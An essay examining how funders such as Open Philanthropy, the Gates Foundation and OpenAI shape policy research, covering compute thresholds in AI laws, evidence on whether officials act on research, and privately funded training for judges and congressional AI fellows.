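Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained that a funder could narrow malaria research without meaning to. In a memo reported by the New York Times in February 2008, he wrote that the Gates Foundation's dominance risked stifling the diversity of scientific views. He thought many leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel" because their funding was linked and each had an interest in protecting the others' work, which made it hard to find independent reviewers. He also objected to pressure to recommend a preventive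 drug treatment for infants on evidence he considered weak.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, denied that it held its scientists captive and said it encouraged outside review. Kochi's memo is the account of one well-placed official who had a dispute of his own, and it doesn't measure how views in the field had changed. The WHO began recommending the infant treatment in 2010, so the foundation may have been right about the medicine, but that wouldn't answer Kochi's worry about the reviewers.

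### How a number of calculations became a legal trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Several laws now use it as a criterion for which models need special scrutiny, and much of the research behind this approach had philanthropic funding.

In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis showing that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to it the year before. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published a longer history of training compute, and several of them founded Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy soon funded. Their work made it possible to rank models by a single number, the compute used to train them.

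Other researchers turned the measurement into a policy option. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, published a list of US policy ideas that included licences for the most advanced models. That July Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out how governments might regulate "frontier" models and discussed a compute cutoff as a simple way to define them. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Open Philanthropy grantee that Senator Cruz later complained about. His co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

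Three months later President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Other governments used similar figures:

| Rule | Training compute that triggers it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
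| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

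The grants are on public record, the papers discuss compute as a trigger, and the laws use it. The evidence connecting the papers to the laws is weaker. The 2023 order gives no source for its figure, although Politico reported that RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had helped to draft the order. The EU's figure emerged late in negotiations among the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It covered GPT-4, while the American figure was above every model that existed at the time, so the EU negotiators did not simply copy the American one.

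Other people were also promoting the idea. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for international oversight of AI projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models. The US government had been restricting exports of powerful AI chips since October 2022, so its officials already treated computing power as something to control. Regulators might well have reached a compute threshold without any foundation's help, because developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before they train it. The funded research probably gave regulators better data and got them there sooner, since the proposal was ready when ChatGPT made politicians more willing to act on AI.

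The choice of measure also affected what legislators argued about. A compute threshold replaces the question of which AI systems are dangerous with the question of which are large. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor and unstable guide to risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Research at Epoch AI supports part of this objection, suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the compute, and fall below the American threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI had already argued in May 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a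 first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

The federal threshold lasted less than fifteen months, but the two state laws still use the figure of 10^26. Those laws may not be secure either, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Even so, the idea has lasted longer than the order that first put it into American policy, which a lobbying victory on the order alone would not have done.

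### Technical research with no policy aim

Most people who wrote about compute thresholds wanted governments to use them. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside an AI model, usually have no rule in mind, but their work can still have political effects.

One way research shapes the questions politicians ask is by making new rules possible. A legislature can't sensibly require developers to check a model's internal workings for signs of deception if nobody knows how to do it. Once a reliable method exists, legislators can consider requiring such checks, whatever the method's inventor thinks of regulation.

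Politicians can also hear about the research before it works. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on the urgency of interpretability. He argued that export controls on chips would preserve an American lead, and that part of this lead could be used to give interpretability time to mature. He was using the field's immaturity to argue for a trade policy, which probably few interpretability researchers had in mind when they did their work.

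Technical safety work can also make it easier to release a product. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, which they hoped would help the systems pursue goals that people cannot easily write down. OpenAI later used a version of the technique to make ChatGPT helpful and mostly inoffensive, and hundreds of millions of people started using it. ChatGPT did more to bring AI to legislators' attention than any policy paper. Christiano has argued that the research sped up commercial AI only modestly and that its safety benefits justified that. If he is right about the speed, the research's political effect was modest too, since something like ChatGPT would have arrived before long anyway.

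A government might also feel less need to regulate if developers can point to impressive safety research. This is plausible but hard to test, because officials who decide against a rule rarely have to explain why. Research that uncovers a frightening behaviour could equally make a government feel more need to regulate.

These examples each concern a single line of research, but Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* examines the whole field and finds its philanthropy unusually focused on technical problems. Campaigners against climate change and for animal welfare framed their causes early on as social problems, whereas AI safety developed around the technical challenge of making a powerful system do what people want. A politician who starts by seeing AI safety as a technical problem will tend to ask whether a model is safe, and may not ask who should own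 it or whether anyone should build it.

Campos and Schiff trace the description to two small, donor-funded groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Terms these groups emphasised, such as "alignment", are now common in AI laboratories and have reached policy. The chapter's evidence for the policy effect is international AI safety workshops and the American government's AI Safety Institute. These examples show that the vocabulary has spread, but a government can name an institute after an idea without changing any rules because of it.

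The same chapter describes AI ethics, the field most concerned with present harms such as discrimination, as unusually successful at getting attention from governments, whose AI strategies very often include long sections on ethics. This is some evidence against the view, held by some critics of AI safety funding, that attention to extinction has crowded out those harms.

### Company money

AI companies also fund policy research, and they have a more obvious stake in the results than a foundation does. Under its Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI (2026) invites outside economists to study ten broad subjects, from hiring to market structure, and judges proposals partly by their relevance to its own priorities. A six-month project would receive $70,000: a $25,000 grant plus $7,500 a month for an assistant. The researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must share interim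 findings and submit publications to OpenAI for review. OpenAI wants to check accuracy, privacy and legal compliance, which seems reasonable because it is supplying private data. It also wants to ensure "appropriate context", which is a vague standard, and the published terms leave open whether it could block a paper.

Publishing research has already caused disagreement inside OpenAI. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company after complaining that its economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

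OpenAI does sometimes publish awkward answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, found a small table in the report showing no meaningful link between a company's revenue per employee and how heavily its staff used ChatGPT. But the revenue figures predated the companies' adoption of ChatGPT, so they could not show whether it had made the companies any money. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had paid two of the report's five authors, both business-school academics, as contractors. This disclosure lets readers treat the findings with more caution, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a study of ChatGPT's effect on revenue.

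OpenAI has been open about its grants to think tanks. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it announced $1 million in cash, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for 14 projects chosen from more than 400 applications. The recipients range from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, so they are unlikely to agree on an answer. Explaining the grants, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called such groups "laboratories of democracy" (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*).

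OpenAI had more influence over the questions, because it asked for work that built on a policy paper it had published in April. It said the aim was to test and challenge its ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, saw a plan to fund research that would advance them. The project summaries partly support both views. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy with more AI in it, and could easily reach conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. The Abundance Institute will study how states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres, which largely takes the data centres for granted. None of the 14 summaries mentions developers' legal liability for harm. The grants average about $71,000 each, which is too little to keep that subject off anyone's agenda, but they make other subjects a little easier to study.

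OpenAI has also been accused of hiding its funding, but the accusations concern advocacy. In spring 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had sought endorsements from child-safety groups without telling them that OpenAI was behind it. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, the Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by the company. The title of Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* calls the groups research organisations, but they were campaigners whom the coalition had asked to support a set of policies. At least two of the groups withdrew their support.

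OpenAI's backing for the California measure that the coalition promoted was already public. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, had announced it jointly with the company in January. The complaint was about who was asking for the endorsements. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo before publication. In June, the company condemned astroturfing, the practice of disguising a sponsored campaign as a popular one, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), and promised to make its case "in our own name". The statement was mainly about election spending and did not mention the coalition.

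Gizmodo also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the child-safety measure, ten times the cash it gave to all 14 policy projects combined. OpenAI's managers may have expected the campaign to matter more, or campaigns may just cost more than white papers.

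## Do policymakers act on research?

A white paper is cheaper than a campaign, but the money is wasted if nobody in government uses the paper. In the 1960s the US government asked Carol Weiss, a sociologist who later taught at Harvard, to evaluate a programme in President Johnson's War on Poverty. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back, according to Dale's *In Conversation* (2003). Weiss then studied what happens to research after it reaches officials, and most later work on the question uses her terms.

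Weiss distinguished two ways of using research. In direct use, an official reads a finding and decides differently because of it. For example, a regulator might delay the release of an AI model after learning that it can help amateurs attack a water plant. In conceptual use, which is slower, officials pick up a way of describing a problem, often without reading the study it came from, and it influences many later decisions. Weiss called this the "enlightenment" function of research. She wrote in a 1977 article that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

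Weiss thought direct use was uncommon because many conditions have to be met at once. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, officials must face a clear decision that depends partly on information, and they must know what information they need. The research must arrive while they are deciding, and its results must be unambiguous, easy to understand and not offensive to strong political interests. In 2003 Weiss told Dale that it was "not very common" for research to cause a particular law to pass, though she mentioned three environmental laws in Ukraine that had come about this way.

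California's SB 53 comes close to meeting these conditions. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on the most advanced AI models. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. The next month, State Senator Scott Wiener added similar requirements to SB 53, which Newsom later signed. The governor had a decision to make and asked for the advice himself. But the academics also had help from advocates, since Encode, the advocacy group that Tallinn funds, was one of the bill's sponsors.

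### Why conceptual use is hard to measure

Weiss's 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions* described how ideas from research reach officials through their staff, expert commissions, the press, interest groups and networks of specialists. By the time a legislator repeats an idea, its source may have been forgotten. Many policies also have no clear moment of decision. People in different offices each take a small step that narrows the options, until a policy exists that nobody consciously chose. An interviewer therefore can't usefully ask those people which study persuaded them.

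An experiment would need a comparison group of officials who had never encountered the idea, but once an idea succeeds, soon no such officials remain. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare describe a survey Weiss conducted in the 1970s. She cut 50 government-funded mental health studies down to two-page summaries and matched them to the jobs of the officials she was surveying. This method can show which studies officials find useful, but an official may praise a summary and never act on it.

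Most of the evidence for enlightenment therefore comes from case studies and from officials' own accounts. Officials have a reason to exaggerate because, as Weiss noted, citing studies shows colleagues and the public that they are good decision makers. The idea is also convenient for funders, since a foundation whose papers have had no visible effect can say that they are changing how people think, which may be true. A striking but mistaken finding can also spread through the same channels as a sound one.

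### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

Direct use is easier to test, and the best experiment on it took place in Brazil, where mayors can make many decisions alone. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a session on raising local tax revenue.

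The session was about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Several randomised trials, two of them in Latin America, had found that such letters work. An instructor spent 30 minutes showing the mayors a sample letter and explaining the results, took questions for another 15, and handed out a printed policy brief.

About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. In the comparison group, 32% did. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, which amounts to about four extra municipalities for every hundred mayors invited. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and about 20 points.

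The municipalities' own tax officials gave almost the same answers as the mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors claimed to use the letters just to please the researchers. It is less certain that the research persuaded the mayors to use them. Some mayors may simply have learned at the session that reminder letters existed, and Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. But more than a year later, the mayors who attended and their tax staff still had more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect.

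The researchers also emailed a link to the policy brief to invited mayors who had missed the session. Few of them clicked on it.

In a companion experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their guesses towards it, and moved them further when the study was large. On average they did not discount results that contradicted their guesses, although about a quarter of the officials did not change their guesses. The experiment measured these changes within minutes, so it can't show whether they lasted.

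### American cities and their own trials

A city that has tested a measure on its own residents should be more likely to act on the result than a mayor who has heard about trials in other countries. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve letters and emails. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter about unpaid fines to see which got more people to pay.

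The cities kept using the new version of the letters after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%), even though almost everything favoured adoption. The letters were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began.

| Trials | Share the cities adopted |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| The new version did better, but not to a statistically significant degree | 25% |
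| The new version did significantly better | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| The city had not sent a similar letter before | 12% |
| The city already sent a similar letter | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities were more likely to adopt the versions with the largest effects, but with so few trials the gap between 17% and 38% could be chance. Whether the city already sent a similar letter mattered far more. Academics and behavioural specialists predicted that this would make a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55.

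DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A department that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, so it only has to change the wording to adopt the better version. A department that wrote a letter specially for the trial has to set up a new routine, and most of these departments sent nothing afterwards. The cities did not choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so some other difference between departments could be responsible. But the same gap appeared between departments within a single city, so it is unlikely to arise just because some cities are better run.

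DellaVigna and colleagues asked staff in cities that had dropped a letter that had worked in a trial what would have helped them most to adopt it. Making it a priority for their leaders came out near the top, and stronger evidence near the bottom. Of 15 contacts who said they remembered a trial's findings, 14 recalled them correctly.

### What Congress cites

Scholars cannot randomly assign research to Congress, so they count how often policy documents cite it. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share of documents that cited at least one scientific paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

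Congressional committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely as Republican ones to cite science in a document, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average in the following two-year Congress.

They also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference. The gap remained when the documents were on the same subject. In one pair of reports on the minimum wage, a left-of-centre think tank cited work on how the gains are distributed, while a right-of-centre one cited work on job losses. Only one of the 62 papers cited in the two reports appeared in both.

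A citation shows that somebody thought a paper would strengthen a public case, but not that the paper changed anyone's mind, since a staff member can look for a supporting study after the committee's leaders have decided. The congressional documents also include witnesses' written statements, and the majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so some of the 196 extra citations may reflect whom Democrats invite more than what they read. Citation counts also miss research that reaches legislators through briefings or newspapers, which is how Weiss thought most research reached them.

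The study also leaves out centrist think tanks, which probably makes the contrast between left and right look sharper than it is across think tanks as a whole. Its funders included Data for Progress, a progressive polling and policy group. This funding doesn't make the counts wrong, and Furnas and colleagues have published their data, but that may not reassure Republicans who already distrust such research. In the study's survey of about 3,500 officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96% of Democrats at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans.

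Two details could discourage people who write about AI. The papers that only one party's committees cited were about eight years old on average, and an AI paper that old now predates GPT-2. Fewer than 2% of those papers were preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), while much AI safety research appears first, or only, as a preprint.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, measured by field how often both parties cited the same papers. For economics papers, this happened about half as often as one would expect if party were irrelevant, and for computer science papers, only 20 to 25% as often. Computer science covers far more than AI, and the congressional records end before ChatGPT appeared, so the overlap on AI research may be different now. Papers cited by both parties do seem to have wider influence.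 Think-tank reports that used them were cited in other policy documents about 37% more often than comparable reports, though this is a correlation and the better reports may have used better sources.

### The evidence on AI policy

No one seems to have traced the research behind AI laws in the same way. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), one of the closest studies, covers 684 federal laws, proposals and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026, and records which of 24 kinds of risk each one mentions and how thoroughly. It can show that a risk has officials' attention, but not whether they learned of it from a study, a lobbyist or a film.

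*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closer to conceptual use. It looks for assumptions about AI that senators and witnesses shared in six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The aim was to investigate the industry's influence on early debates about legislation. A close reading of transcripts can show that an assumption was common at the hearings, but not whether the senators got it from AI companies, academic papers or each other.

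In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee criticized AI safety research in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the government's AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside researchers. They wrote that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts. They also pointed to disagreements within the field over its scope and definitions, and questioned how NIST would choose whom to fund. Press reports said RAND was among the intended recipients of the funding.

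The letter gives the opinion of a few legislators and is not a survey of the field. But members of both parties signed it, and the committee oversees NIST, so the agency had to take it seriously. Two months later, Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter to support its case that AI safety methods were "contested" and lacked scientific validity. Data & Society, a research group that studies technology's social effects, wanted NIST to develop methods that protect people's rights. Weiss called this kind of use the "mobilization of support", although Data & Society was using a criticism of research instead of a finding.

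One reason for the committee's complaint may be that AI has no established way to determine what its experts agree on. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that the field produces plenty of evidence but has few ways to summarise it and no process for forming a consensus. He considers the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, the best summary available. Climate scientists have had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since 1988. Its scientists debate in repeated meetings, put their report through several rounds of outside review, and use a fixed vocabulary for how sure they are, so a senator who doubts a single climate paper can consult the panel's report. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, which might eventually do something similar.

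### From reminder letters to AI rules

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial. A rule that makes AI companies delay a product is none of these things, and the companies can pay people to oppose it. A Brazilian mayor can order the letters without anyone else's approval, whereas a federal AI law needs the approval of both houses of Congress and usually the president. One briefing is therefore unlikely to raise the chance that a contested AI rule is adopted by close to ten percentage points.

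Research might not need a large effect on AI policy to matter. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that California passes a strong AI law could matter more than reminder letters in hundreds of small towns, because many leading AI companies are based there. Officials may also have more to learn about AI than about collecting taxes, since a third of the mayors in the comparison group already used reminders, while few legislators could say what a new model can do.

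The finding that strong evidence hardly mattered may not apply to AI policy either. Nobody had much reason to attack a trial of two parking-fine letters, but opponents of an AI rule will look for weaknesses in the studies behind it, and the Science Committee's letter shows how easily one group can use another's criticism to make its own case. Good evidence may be worth funding as a defence, even if it rarely wins the argument. Weiss thought evidence counted most when the competing groups were about equally strong or important people had not yet taken a side. That seems to describe AI policy in 2023 fairly well, but less well now that companies and campaigners have committed themselves to particular bills.

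The result about inertia seems the most likely to apply to AI. An AI safety institute that already tests models can add another test fairly easily, which may be why institutes have, according to Coefficient Giving, adopted benchmarks it funded. A licensing system for AI developers would need new staff, a budget and probably a law, none of which a convincing paper provides. If the result does apply, research will affect policy fastest where a government already has a procedure to adjust, and donors who want something entirely new should expect to fund other work as well as research.

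A donor who only funds a paper and posts it online is doing much the same as emailing the absent mayors a link, which most of them ignored. The mayors who changed their policy had an invitation from an organisation they trusted, an instructor who could answer questions, and a sample letter to copy. A research grant can cover this kind of work, and much of it would not count as lobbying under American tax law. But Weiss observed that legislators often listen more readily to interest groups than to researchers, because they know what an interest group wants and wonder about a supposedly neutral academic's motives. A study may therefore have more effect once an advocacy group has taken it up.

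Neither experiment compared a briefing with a lobbying campaign, so we can't tell from them which would have done more with the same money. Funders could learn more by copying the Brazilian design. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, many of whom are now voting on AI bills. A donor could offer a randomly chosen half of them a briefing on the evidence, then compare how the two groups vote over the next two years. Legislators would talk to one another, which would make the comparison less accurate, and the trial would miss the effects of ideas that take a decade to spread. It would still give a better estimate of what a briefing on AI achieves than anyone has now.

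## What follows when a funder trains the experts?

A busy legislator may forget an hour-long briefing on AI by the next vote, but an adviser in the legislator's office can answer questions all year. Some AI safety funders therefore pay for scholarships, courses and fellowships as well as studies.

The influence builds in steps. A foundation offers scholarships, and a student who would have joined a software company writes a thesis on AI risk instead. A fellowship later pays the graduate to work for a senator who has no one on staff who understands how AI models work. When a bill arrives, the senator asks the new adviser what matters in it. The adviser answers honestly, but the answer depends on years of learning which dangers are serious, which evidence is good and which remedies are realistic. The foundation doesn't need to ask for anything, or even know that the bill exists, to influence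 that advice.

Any of these steps can fail. The graduate may take a job at an AI company, the senator may ignore the advice, or the adviser may decide that the foundation is wrong.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists call a group of specialists like this an "epistemic community". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share:

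- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and what would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a practical project to which they apply their expertise, presumably because they think people will benefit.

Haas argued that expert communities gain influence when governments face technical uncertainty. Most ministers could not judge for themselves how to respond to a possible threat to the ozone layer, so they came to rely on specialists' advice. If those specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies, their view of the problem can become the official one.

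Experts' influence has limits. One contributor to the issue studied the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only on issues away from the main political fights. Haas accepted that the distribution of power still strongly affects whether governments do what the experts prefer.

AI safety researchers fit most of the definition. They probably fit it least well on standards of evidence, which the House Science Committee's leaders questioned in their 2023 letter. Haas also expected expert networks to grow as governments asked for advice, but a large donor can build one before any government asks. When a donor does this, agreement among the experts is weaker evidence that they are right, because the donor may have chosen people who already agreed.

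### Economics lessons for judges

The best measurement of how privately funded training affects officials comes from the American courts. In 1976 Henry Manne, a legal scholar, started a two-week economics course for federal judges. The organisers paid all the judges' expenses, including a beachside hotel, and invited their families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each and getting it from all of them. His pitch relied heavily on antitrust, the law against monopolies.

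By 1990, 40% of federal judges had taken the course. Both Republican and Democratic appointees went, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the liberal Supreme Court justice, praised the teaching. The lecturers included Paul Samuelson as well as Milton Friedman, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, noticed that the liberals got the safer topics, such as supply and demand.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, examined about 200,000 decisions of the federal appeal courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. They measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. They chose this comparison because judges who attended already differed from those who never did.

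This method works only if the year a judge attended had little to do with a change in the judge's views. Manne took applicants in order, and from 1977 until the late 1980s more applied than he could fit, so some judges had to wait for a later session. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so the trained judges are unlikely to have simply heard different cases.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
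|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up by 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Appeal votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by about 16 percentage points | May have begun before the course |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up by about 6 percentage points | Statistically clear for only about two years |
| Conservative appeal votes in economic cases | Up by 30 percentage points in the short run, but only 5 on the lowest estimate | Data cover 5% of cases |
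| Appeal votes on antitrust | No clear change | About 100 cases |

The votes against regulators matter most for policy, but their timing is also the most in doubt. Judges already seem to have been turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended the training. This shift disappears under several reasonable variations of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing.

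The evidence is thinnest on antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money. In the abstract of their 2022 working paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu reported that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. That claim does not appear in the abstract of the version published in 2026.

The course seems to have made sentences harsher even though it did not emphasise criminal law. The judges may have applied the general idea that stiffer penalties deter crime to cases their teachers had hardly discussed. The increase was about 4 points for drug crimes, which was not statistically significant, compared with 8 points for other crimes. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. If they are right, the judges absorbed quite specific opinions along with the theory. The companies that funded the course had probably never thought about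 how it might affect sentencing.

Ash and colleagues estimate that the course could account for about a tenth of the rise in conservative appeal-court votes between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their lowest estimate of the course's effect, 5 percentage points, by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. The figure is rough because the 5-point estimate is imprecise and the method can confidently identify only short-run effects.

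The study can't separate the effect of the lectures from the effect of everything that came with them. The organisers sent judges further reading and invited them to more events, and some judges probably met law professors who later recommended clerks to them. Republican appointees who took the course were also more likely to join the Federalist Society. Neither the lectures nor these contacts counted as lobbying under tax law. A funder who pays for training usually pays for such contacts too, so the combined effect may be more useful to know.

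Federal judges decide cases themselves and serve for life, whereas a fellow in a Senate office can only advise and may leave after a year. A trained adviser would therefore probably change fewer decisions than a trained judge. But Manne's training of judges lasted only two weeks, while many AI specialists spend years in programmes supported by the same few donors.

### Climate lessons for judges

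Critics attacked Manne's course for its funding almost from the start. In 1980 the Washington Post ran a story headlined "Big Corporations Bankroll Seminars For U.S. Judges". Republicans now make much the same complaint about the Environmental Law Institute, whose Climate Judiciary Project says it has taught more than 2,000 state and federal judges.

In January 2026 two Republican chairmen, Jim Jordan and Darrell Issa, wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, arguing that the institute's courses favour people who sue fossil-fuel companies (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). They objected, for example, that the teaching materials gave the political-question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to elected politicians, only "limited" relevance in climate cases. They also said that the teachers had ties to climate campaigners, and that the institute had announced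 in 2022 that it would focus on places where courts were going to hear climate cases.

The chairmen wanted stricter disclosure. An organiser must report a private seminar only if it offers a federal judge more than $480 in expenses, and courses run by the National Judicial College, one of the institute's partners, are exempt. The chairmen found only one of the institute's programmes in the public record.

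The Environmental Law Institute's lawyer had already told the House Judiciary Committee, in a reply the committee quoted in another letter, that the project does not take part in litigation, coordinate with the parties or advise judges how to rule. The institute says most judges are generalists who need help understanding scientific evidence.

Even if all of this is true, the courses could still change how judges rule. Manne's teachers presented economics as a general way of thinking rather than simply telling judges which side should win, and the rulings still seem to have changed. But nobody has published a comparable study of the climate courses. A researcher would need to know who attended and when. Ash and colleagues learned this about Manne's courses partly through freedom-of-information requests. In April the House Judiciary Committee complained that the institute had identified 121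 federal judges at only seven of 24 events. Even with full lists, there might be too few climate cases to detect an effect.

Manne admitted judges in order of application, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting the ones his donors wanted. The institute is more open to that accusation because it plans to concentrate on courts with climate cases, although judges on those courts also have the most obvious need for the science.

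The April letter alleged that the New Venture Fund had given large sums to both the institute and law firms involved in climate cases. In May the House Judiciary Committee sought testimony on whether the institute had coordinated with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and *A Climate of Bias* (House Judiciary Committee Republicans, 2026) announced a hearing for 19 November. *Fossil fuel industry engaged in ‘judicial influence,’ climate lawyers tell Republicans* (Clark, 2026) reports one law firm's reply that oil and gas lawyers sit on the board of the organisation under investigation and help it raise money.

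### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The best-known AI programme of this kind is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022. The funder had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

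The fellows funded with that sum worked in influential offices. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI. Others worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

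An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among the fellows' duties. What they did in practice is less clear. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology. The Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee later hired permanently, had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding.

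Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw legislators' attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest and thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had funded OpenAI.

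Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policies. He said Horizon neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks nor directed them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it. However, in an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

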